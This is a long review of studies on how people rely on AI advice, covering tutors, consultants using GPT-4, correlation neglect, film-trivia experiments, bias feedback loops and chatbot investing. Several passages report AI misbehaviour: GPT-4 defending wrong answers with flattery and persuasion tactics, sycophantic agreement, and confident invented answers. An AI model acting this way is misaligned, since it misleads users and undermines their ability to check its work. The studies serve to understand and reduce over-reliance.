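Tutors pressed the button in only about 30% of sessions. If having the button made no difference in the other sessions, the overall gain of 4 points implies a gain of roughly 13 points in sessions where they used it (4 divided by 0.3). The researchers' own estimate was 14. That is a large effect, but tutors with the button had also received extra training, which might have helped them a little even when they didn't press it.

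An AI classifier sorted the tutors' messages by teaching move. Tutors with the button had about 10% higher odds of asking pupils to explain their thinking and about 10% lower odds of offering generic praise such as "good try". They also gave away answers slightly less often, though that could be chance. Requests for an explanation made up only 3% of messages, so a 10% increase means about 33 in every thousand instead of 30. Three more requests per thousand messages seem unlikely to have produced the whole gain. The suggestions may also have made explanations clearer, which the classifier wouldn't have detected.

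In an early pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated tutors. The researchers fixed the delay before the trial. Some tutors found the suggestions too advanced and rewrote them for younger children. The study found no effect on end-of-year tests, but it lasted under two months and most pupils had little contact with tutors who used the tool. Wang and colleagues left it to later research to measure how much tutors retain when they no longer have the tool, so the study has no equivalent of the outage test.

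### Who asks for the prompt, and who can judge it

| | Emergency dispatch | Customer support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the prompt | The software | The software | The tutor |
| What it offers | A warning | A reply to send | Three replies to choose from |
| Time to judge it | Seconds, with the caller on the line | Longer, in a typed chat | Longer, while the pupil works |
| First sign of whether it was right | Often only when an ambulance arrives | The customer's next message | The pupil's next attempt |

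When a tutor has to press a button to get a prompt, it doesn't interrupt her, and it arrives when she already wants help. But she has to know that she needs help before she will press the button. A tutor can see that a pupil has got a sum wrong, but a dispatcher who has missed a cardiac arrest has no reason to press anything. For mistakes that people can't notice themselves, the software has to prompt them without being asked, which makes its false alarms matter much more.

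Software also triggered the prompts in customer support, where they worked, so the trigger can't fully explain the different results. A suggested reply does part of the agent's job, and the agent can easily ignore a bad one. The alert gave the dispatcher more to do at a critical point in the call. The technology also differed, since the dispatch software was a classifier that predated the current generation of language models. A fair test would vary one feature at a time within the same job, for instance by giving some dispatchers an alert and others a probability that stays on the screen.

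Seeing results quickly helps people learn when to follow a prompt, which may be why support agents followed more suggestions over time while dispatchers kept ignoring alerts. But the first result a person sees can be the wrong one to learn from. At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings at the end of the chat but came back with the same problem as often as before.

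## Consultants who divide work with AI or interleave it

Tutors, support agents and dispatchers received prompts in a form someone else had fixed, but a consultant with an ordinary chat window can choose how to work with the AI. She can hand it an entire assignment, hand over parts, or go back and forth with it throughout. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, people had the same AI for the same assignment, and a follow-up examined how they had chosen to work.

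### One task GPT-4 could do and one it couldn't

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 BCG consultants, most of them early in their careers. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. People can't easily guess where this boundary lies because tasks on either side may look equally hard. Each consultant first did a task without AI, then was randomly assigned to do a similar one without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Good work could count towards their bonuses.

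About half the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, which included proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The others wrote a memo advising a fictional company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this second case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer.

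| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: clarity and persuasiveness of the memo (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brands: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

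The gains on the shoe task are well supported. Consultants in the weaker half gained most, but the stronger half also improved. Graders with experience in shoe design found a larger benefit than the original graders had.

On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, which suggests that consultants relied on it too much. Those with prompt training did worst, although the evidence that they did worse than the other GPT-4 users is weak.

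GPT-4 also made wrong answers look better. Graders who didn't know the right answer gave correct memos written without AI an average of just under 6. The researchers estimate, after adjustment, that a wrong memo written with GPT-4 would score around 7. The estimate is rough, because only about 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI. But a manager who reviews such memos for clarity and coherence could easily prefer the wrong one.

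These limits applied to GPT-4 in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks within AI's abilities. Current models can work for hours on far longer assignments, and can probably handle a case that depends on reading a spreadsheet alongside interview notes. The experiment is still useful evidence of what skilled people do when an AI they have good reason to trust is wrong, which remains relevant where current models make mistakes.

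### Three styles on the same case

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) described two styles, centaurs and cyborgs, in the working paper that preceded the article. Steven Randazzo and colleagues later analysed the chats of 244 consultants and added a third, self-automators. These are almost certainly the same consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case, since that group also numbered 244.

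*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that centaurs did the analysis themselves and handed small pieces of work to GPT-4. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, got the formula, and did the calculation in Excel. Centaurs also used GPT-4 for background information and to polish text they had written.

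Cyborgs were consultants who used GPT-4 at every stage. They might break the case into steps, have GPT-4 analyse one brand, add more data and ask for the analysis again, then object if the result conflicted with their own view. Self-automators pasted all the material into one or two prompts and used the memo GPT-4 returned. Of these, 44% changed nothing, and the rest made only superficial edits.

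Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, distinguish the styles by who decides what to do and who decides how to do it:

| | Centaurs | Cyborgs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 14% | 60% | 27% |
| Who decides what to do | Consultant | Consultant | AI |
| Who decides how to do it | Consultant | Largely the AI | AI |
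| Accuracy | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lower |
| Reported gain in skill | Knowledge of the subject | Skill in using AI | None |

Self-automators made one large sequential hand-off, and centaurs made several small ones. Cyborgs came closest to live feedback, although GPT-4 was turn-based.

### What the ranking depends on

The experiment's totals limit how much the styles can have differed in accuracy. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 159 (65%) chose the right brand. About 34 of the 244 were centaurs, who were the most accurate group. The other 210 or so must therefore have been right less than 65% of the time, but at least about 60% of the time, which is the rate if every centaur was right. Together, these cyborgs and self-automators did roughly 20 to 25 percentage points worse than consultants with no AI, though one of the two groups may have been more accurate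 than the other.

The centaurs' lead doesn't show that GPT-4 helped them reach the right answer. If they were right 84.5% of the time, they only matched the people who worked without it. With a sample of 34, their measured accuracy could also easily be off by 12 to 15 points in either direction.

The order might reverse on another task. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, which favours consultants who do the analysis themselves. On the shoe task, BCG found that people gained most when they didn't try to improve GPT-4's output. With a current model that solves the brand case, self-automators would probably be both the fastest and the most accurate. To choose a style on accuracy alone, a consultant needs to know how likely the AI is to be wrong on the task at hand, and the consultants in this study misjudged that.

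The findings about skill are more tentative. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that the researchers recorded the consultants' exchanges with the AI and interviewed them afterwards. People with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the case, long enough to pick up a formula but hardly long enough to gain or lose expertise. The accounts also differ about cyborgs. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained their knowledge of the subject, while Walsh reports that they gained little. A better test would be to give everyone a new case to solve without AI some weeks later.

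### When consultants questioned the answer

Cyborgs, the consultants who interleaved their work with AI, asked GPT-4 to check its work, pointed out contradictions and pushed back, all of which are usually recommended as safeguards. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justifications of wrong answers sometimes convinced these consultants anyway.

A related study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, examined how 72 BCG consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing among a fictional company's clothing brands. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation harder the more they challenged it. It first added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, offered flattery and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider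 range of tactics, including claims to credibility and language that presented GPT-4 and the consultant as partners.

Suppose a consultant objects that the interview with the head of sales contradicts GPT-4's choice of brand. GPT-4 thanks her, apologises, produces a new table of growth rates and recommends the same brand. The reply looks like a fresh check, but the table comes from the same spreadsheet that led to the wrong choice.

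How much such a reply should reassure her depends on how often the AI defends right and wrong answers. If $d_R$ is the share of its right answers that it defends when challenged, and $d_W$ is the share of its wrong ones, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{defended})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{defended})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{d_R}{d_W}$$

A consultant might think the AI's answer is 60% likely to be right, which is odds of 1.5. If the AI defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its defence raises the probability only to 61%. If it still defends 95% of its right answers but gives up half of its wrong ones when challenged, a defence raises the probability to 74%. An eloquent defence is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a system that defends nearly everything. The consultant will also become too confident if she counts the same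 spreadsheet twice. The centaur's calculation in Excel is a better check because its result doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 admits a mistake.

The study of the 72 consultants is good evidence of the kinds of arguments GPT-4 produced, but weaker evidence that those arguments changed people's minds. Measuring their effect would require each consultant's answer before and after the challenge. It would also require cases where GPT-4 was right, because a firm defence can then stop someone from abandoning a correct answer.

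The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023, doubts that the case has a correct answer, and adds that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor. His doubt about the case is less convincing, at least if it is the one in the main experiment, where 84.5% of consultants working without AI chose the same brand. His point about the model's age is fair, because developers have changed how chat assistants respond to criticism, and some assistants give way too easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) examines how models change their stance under persuasion. An assistant that gives in to any objection is no better for checking an answer, because the consultant can talk it out of a correct one.

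### Whether the style or the person made the difference

The consultants chose their own styles, so the best analysts may have preferred to work as centaurs. On the brand case, consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 points less likely to be right, and those who had solved the earlier case without AI were about 11 points more likely. If all the centaurs had longer tenure and had solved the earlier case, while only half of the others had each advantage, centaurs would be about 11 points more accurate even if style made no difference.

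Finding the answer could also shape how a consultant works with AI. A consultant who notices the crucial interview early already knows what to write, so she may need GPT-4 only for a formula and some editing. She would then count as a centaur because she had solved the case, rather than the other way round. A style may not be a stable habit either, since designers working alongside an agent often switched between watching it, joining in and leaving it alone.

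Within the experiment, the prompt training comes closest to a randomised test of working style. Candelon and colleagues write that participants did not receive different instructions about how to work with AI, but if the follow-up covers the same 244 people, about half of them had received the training. It might have encouraged more back-and-forth or made people confident enough to hand over the whole case. The trained group's shorter working time fits the second explanation slightly better. Comparing the mix of styles in the trained and untrained groups would help show which explanation is right.

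A proper test would assign the styles at random and could use software to help enforce them. One group could send the case to the AI only once. Another could ask general questions but not upload the case, a third would have to consult the AI at every stage, and a fourth would work without AI. The test would need to include both cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, in realistic proportions. Researchers would also have to compare participants by assigned style, even those who ignored it, because dropping people who found a style unworkable would make it look better than it is.

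Such a test would need about 325 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% accuracy on a single case. Giving each person several cases would reduce that number. Software is less of an obstacle than it was. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform for setting up live experiments with people and AI agents, including random assignment, chat and shared workspaces, from a single configuration file.

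Recent experiments have varied other aspects of how people work with AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly gave people either a human or an AI partner. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI. *CentaurEval* (2025) comes closer to testing centaurs against cyborgs, because it compares programmers working alone, an AI coding assistant working alone, the assistant with a researcher who fixes only procedural failures, and programmers using the assistant freely. But the programmers in the last group still choose whether to work as centaurs or cyborgs.

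## Chat advice and how agreement and habit become over-reliance

When consultants challenged GPT-4, it mostly produced more arguments for the same answer. An assistant that agrees with its user poses a different risk, because it can make her more confident without giving her new evidence. Over many exchanges, people may also stop checking the AI's answers, pick up its biases or steer it towards their own. Some of these effects depend on going back and forth with the AI, but others would arise even from a single finished answer.

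### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having an infection. She then notices a rash that is four times as likely in patients who have the infection as in those who don't. This raises the odds of infection from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. She asks a chat assistant, which weighs the same rash and also answers 50%. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats the reply as a second, independent clue, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 4:1, or 80%.

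The same reply would have justified 80% if the assistant had used a different clue of equal strength, such as a blood test she hadn't seen. To decide how far to move, she therefore needs to know what evidence the number rests on. Researchers use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent. Infobae reports that Amine Bennouna, who helped to model it for AI advice, compares the result to an echo chamber.

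*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines informational overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues that both have}}{\text{clues that the AI has}}$$

When the overlap is 0, all the information behind the AI's answer is new to her, and when it is 1, none of it is. The benefit of advice is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using the advice badly. A perfectly rational person has no penalty, so advice can't make her do worse on average. A person who ignores the overlap does worse with the AI than without it whenever the penalty exceeds the value of the new information.

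The same six researchers wrote a successor in November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the idea to yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the start. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ stand for the strength of the person's evidence and the AI's. If she ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, two thresholds determine the outcome:

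$$\tau_{\text{aug}} = (2\lambda - 1)\,\tau_H \qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{auto}} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\lambda}}{4\lambda}\,\tau_H$$

An AI below the first threshold causes impairment: she would do better alone. Above that threshold, the advice improves her decisions, which is augmentation. Above the second threshold, the advice still helps her, but the AI would score higher without her, so automation is best. Synergy occurs only between the two thresholds. If the overlap is no more than half, the first threshold disappears and advice always helps her.

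In this model, someone working alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the thresholds translate into accuracy. For a person who is right 76% of the time alone, they are:

| Overlap | Advice hurts her if the AI alone scores | The pair does best if the AI alone scores | The AI does best alone if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Up to 82% | Above 82% |
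| 70% | Below 67% | 67–79% | Above 79% |
| 90% | Below 74% | 74–77% | Above 77% |

At 90% overlap, a better AI can make her less accurate. As the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%, hers falls slightly, from 76% to about 75% at its lowest, because she gains little new information but has more old information to count twice. Double counting affects her confidence much more than her yes-or-no answers, because repeating the evidence she already has usually pushes her further in the direction she was already leaning. It matters most when a probability triggers an action. For example, a doctor who treats when the probability is above 60% would wait at 50% and treat at 80%.

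### How a conversation increases the overlap

Correlation neglect can happen after a single hand-off, such as when a radiologist reads a scan and then sees that the AI has marked the same spot. Chat makes this mistake easier because users give the assistant their own evidence.

A doctor should combine an assistant's answer with her own evidence only if the assistant hasn't already used that evidence. Suppose the assistant has a test result that triples the odds of infection, and the doctor has seen only the patient's rash. If she doesn't mention the rash, the assistant answers 43%. She can treat that answer as independent of the rash, combine the two and correctly reach 75%. If she mentions the rash first, the assistant combines both clues and answers 75%, which she should accept. If she then adds the rash again, she counts it twice and reaches 92%.

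Asking again makes this worse. If the assistant bases its replies only on the rash, but she treats each reworded reply as new evidence, her confidence rises from 50% to 80% after one reply and to 94% after two.

An assistant can also repeat the user's opinion instead of her evidence, as GPT-4 seemed to do when doctors pasted in their own assessments. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found sycophancy across leading models and found that it increased users' trust and dependence. An assistant's agreement is no evidence for a doctor's diagnosis if it would have agreed with any diagnosis she proposed. The assistant can only echo an opinion that the user has revealed, but one leading question is enough to reveal it.

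### What the gain of 2.6 points measures

MIT announced the new work on 30 November 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ*. Press reports highlighted a gain of 2.6 percentage points from adjusting people's trust in the AI. That figure comes from the November paper, not the February one, and was simulated rather than measured in people whose trust had been adjusted.

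Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered alone, then saw a reply from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Participants who saw GPT-4o's replies reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Those who saw Llama's replies reached 79.5%, and Llama alone would have scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

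Under-reliance was the main problem. People gave GPT-4o's evidence only about 28% of the weight an ideally rational person would have. They still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements, probably because its evidence was so much stronger than theirs. The researchers then simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. Copying GPT-4o every time would have been slightly more accurate.

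With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only two numbers, while participants could read Llama's reply and sometimes see that its reasoning was bad. Advice to trust AI more is therefore sound only when the model is reliable, and people may be fairly good at noticing when they shouldn't trust a weak model.

ChatBench was also a poor test for double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in maths, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. These participants gave the AI so little weight that the model predicts impairment only when the overlap exceeds 86%. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't show how much of it they noticed. This experiment doesn't show agreement misleading people, though the model remains a good explanation of how it could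 mislead two readers of the same X-ray.

In the model, distrusting the AI limits how much double counting harms a person's judgement. Raising her trust without correcting the double counting could therefore make her less accurate when the overlap is high.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also give up their doubt altogether when an AI gives them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for its answer.

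The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash got these questions wrong almost every time.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Declined to answer, replication | 44% | 3% |
| Declined to answer, advice shown without a request | 35% | 1% |
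| Correct answers, nothing at stake | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Confidence out of 100, nothing at stake | 30 | 76 |

Capraro told IBM Think that this looked more like outsourcing the judgement than weighing a second opinion. The drop in correct answers supports that reading. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have kept the answers they already knew and accepted wrong ones only for the rest. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

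In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. On those terms, it pays to answer only when a participant is more than 50% sure. One experiment repeated the terms before every question. Without AI, participants declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong. With AI, they declined 8%, got 16% right and got about 76% wrong. At those rates, a participant given six questions would lose an average of about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

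Money made people more careful. With payments at stake, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. Money also raised their willingness to decline by roughly the same amount with and without AI, although that willingness started much lower with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had instead predicted that AI would weaken this effect.

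These figures don't measure ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the AI would fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest of the six. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, people who copied it would have been right about as often, and the disappearance of "I don't know" would have been an improvement. The experiments can't show whether people would also say "I don't know" less often with a reliable AI, or how often a bad answer replaces a good one in daily life.

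The paper goes too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person could know beforehand, and participants didn't know which model they were using. Someone whose own chatbot usually gets film trivia right had some reason to trust this one. Confidence of 76 is harder to defend when the answer is an obscure detail that the person can't recognise as right.

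The effect didn't require a conversation. In four of the five experiments, participants saw a single prerecorded reply, and in one of those they hadn't asked for it. A longer exchange might restore some doubt, for example if the user asked how the assistant knew the colour of a turtle. It might also reduce doubt further, as happened with some of the consultants who questioned GPT-4.

### Why people rely too little in some experiments and too much in others

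The ChatBench participants gave the AI too little weight, while the film participants mostly abandoned their own judgement. The difference probably has a lot to do with whether people already had a good answer of their own. ChatBench participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and 61% of those answers were right. Most film participants had no good answer of their own and could see the AI's before writing one. An AI's answer has the most influence on people who have nothing to compare it with, and they are also the least able to check it.

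Live trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) fit this explanation. Teams offered their own guesses and could mute their AI teammate, which they did in 30% to 100% of cases depending on the round's theme. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help and over-relied on it in 1.7%. Confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what one already believes, was a main cause of their mistakes. The teams leaned slightly towards under-reliance even though they interacted with the AI in real time, so frequent exchange doesn't produce over-reliance by itself.

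### How reliance becomes a habit

Habits form through repetition, and neither the film questions nor the infection example involved any. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a summary of this line of research for policymakers, reports that people relied more over time on formats that gave direct answers. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

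The summary gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. People who dislike checking might rely more on the chatbot at the start and miss more errors at the end, which could explain the link between the two even if the chatbot didn't change them. The comparison between formats is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which people chose to rely on the chatbot.

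A habit like this can begin with reasonable decisions. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and an undetected mistake wastes 20. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above 5%. A new user might estimate that chance as $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ correct answers in a row, a standard rule for someone who starts with no idea how reliable a source is. After 18 correct answers, her estimate has fallen to 5% and she stops checking. If she then moves on to questions that the AI gets wrong 30% of the time, she won't find out, because she learned about its reliability by checking. The fact-checkers who searched less when the AI was confident were better protected, because they still learned after each answer whether they had been right.

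Repeated hand-offs can produce the same habit. Claude Code users approved more dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start of a session, even though each request was separate and complete. Live exchange speeds this up because it fits more replies into an hour, and complete answers from a chatbot give people less reason to think between replies. Long use may also weaken people's own skills. In a month-long study by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people became better at spotting false news while discussing it with a chatbot, but some became worse at spotting it alone.

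### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

An AI can also change the answers people give before they see its advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" for 53% of all the sets.

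The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. At first they called 51% of the sets sad before seeing the classifier's answer, and by the last block of trials this had risen to 61%. They couldn't have been copying its answer for each set, so they had learned to see faces as sadder.

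The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", nothing in the faces helps to predict the label, so the best strategy is to say "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels called every set sad. When the researchers instead used accurate labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "sad", the classifier called 53% of new sets sad, adding no bias. People's real answers were between these two cases, at 63% accuracy.

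A chain of people didn't exaggerate the bias. Those who studied earlier participants' answers went on to call 55% of sets sad, and the people who interacted with them did not become detectably more biased. To find out whether the AI's answers or its reputation caused the difference, the researchers also gave some participants a false description of the source:

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | Changed their answer when the two disagreed | Own "sad" answers, first to last block |
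|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI's | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI's | A person's | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People's | AI's | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People's | People's | 11% | No significant change |

People gave way roughly two or three times as often when answers were labelled as coming from an AI, whoever had actually produced them. Both the label and the AI's more consistent answers contributed to the gradual drift. Spatola's research on complex judgements, by contrast, found that human experts influenced people more than algorithms did. This may be because people expect a computer to be good at averaging faces and an expert to be good at harder questions.

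A second task shows that an AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised participants' own estimates by about 2 points after 30 trials. In a follow-up with more trials, participants' average bias reached 5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two had influenced them equally.

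These results make reliance harder to measure. Experiments usually treat a person's provisional answer as her own unaided judgement. But if she has worked through hundreds of cases with the same AI, her provisional answers may have moved closer to the AI's. She will then disagree with it less often, and counting how often she switches to its answer will not capture this earlier influence. Having people answer first keeps the AI's view of the current case from affecting their provisional answers, but what they absorbed from earlier cases can still affect them.

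The experiment tested only one pass around the loop. People's answers trained the classifier, and the classifier influenced new people, but nobody trained a second classifier on those people's answers. A snowball effect would need that next step, and the effect might level off as people noticed the errors. The faces were also visible for only half a second, so participants had little evidence for resisting the classifier's influence, whereas a doctor who sees biopsy results has more.

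None of this required live exchange. Participants traded finished answers, and in another of the experiments they only looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. After this repeated exposure, they were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. But a live system could complete the loop faster if it kept learning from the answers its users accepted.

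### Investors who steer the AI

A user can also make an AI's advice worse by pushing it towards what she already believes. Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman studied this in *AI meets DIY*, a May 2026 paper using records from a US investment adviser that runs on ChatGPT models. Swedroe describes the results under the same title. The data cover 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024, in which the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios. Investors bought about 10% of them.

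The researchers measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates:

$$S = \frac{R - R_f}{\sigma}$$

Each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower return-to-risk ratio over the following two quarters, and naming a particular stock or fund was associated with a 9.5% lower ratio. The portfolios were riskier but didn't earn less on average, so a 9.5% lower ratio means that their returns fluctuated about 10% more. Investors asked for shares that had recently risen and ended up with fewer different holdings.

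The investors also bought portfolios with lower ratios than the ones they ignored, again because of higher risk. The odds of a purchase were 43% higher when the AI's language was positive than when it was neutral, although a positive tone does not indicate a portfolio's quality. Financially sophisticated investors could name particular stocks without any loss, but they did no better than others when they sent many messages or chose among the recommendations.

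Investors chose how many messages to send, so the results may partly reflect who they were. Someone who enjoys risk may both talk more and want riskier shares. The comparison within conversations is more convincing because it holds the investor constant, and the last portfolio consistently did worse than the first. But the people who kept going were those whom the first portfolio hadn't satisfied. If they asked for more risk because they wanted it, the AI did what they asked, and a lower Sharpe ratio isn't a mistake. An investor with most of her savings in a broad fund can sensibly use a small account for a few shares she likes. The records also begin in a single five-month period, so the same requests might have produced better portfolios in another market.

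Researchers could test this better by letting every investor ask for changes, randomly deciding whether the AI acts on them, and comparing the resulting portfolios. They should also ask investors beforehand how much risk they want. LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* describes a related online experiment with random assignment, in which Damm, Bauer, Hett and Pelizzon studied the move from search engines to language models. According to its title, their paper found that language models bring more people into the stock market but also strengthen their search for confirmation.

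Of these effects, the investors' steering depends most on back-and-forth exchange. A single request can contain a bias, such as the name of a favourite share, but only a conversation lets the user keep revising the advice until it suits her. An investor who rejects a well-spread portfolio is at first relying on the AI too little. By the sixth message, the portfolio contains the shares she suggested. Buying them can then become over-reliance if she treats the AI's approval as an independent judgement, when it partly reflects her own opinion.

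## Attempts to reduce over-reliance

When an investor keeps asking a chatbot for a riskier portfolio, nothing in the conversation prompts her to stop and think. Researchers have tried to encourage reflection by adding a pause before the AI's answer, paying people to think for themselves, or telling them afterwards whether they were right. Several pauses and payments have made people follow AI less, but improving their decisions has been harder because they also reject more of its good advice.

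### Making people think before they accept

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a doctor reason about the case, such as a checklist or a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained how much carbohydrate it would save. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

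Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** they made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
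|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, and accuracy across all meals didn't improve.

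If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, in those cases, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with a forcing design. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this 5-point loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain when it was wrong.

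The experiment doesn't show which of the three pause designs is best, since they didn't differ significantly. The fall in over-reliance may also have more than one cause. With the "ask" design, for example, some people may have avoided a wrong suggestion because they never clicked the button.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount at picking the ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps high scorers comes from the harder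 part of the task, choosing the swap. High scorers also liked the forcing designs less than the others did.

### Questions and delays with language models

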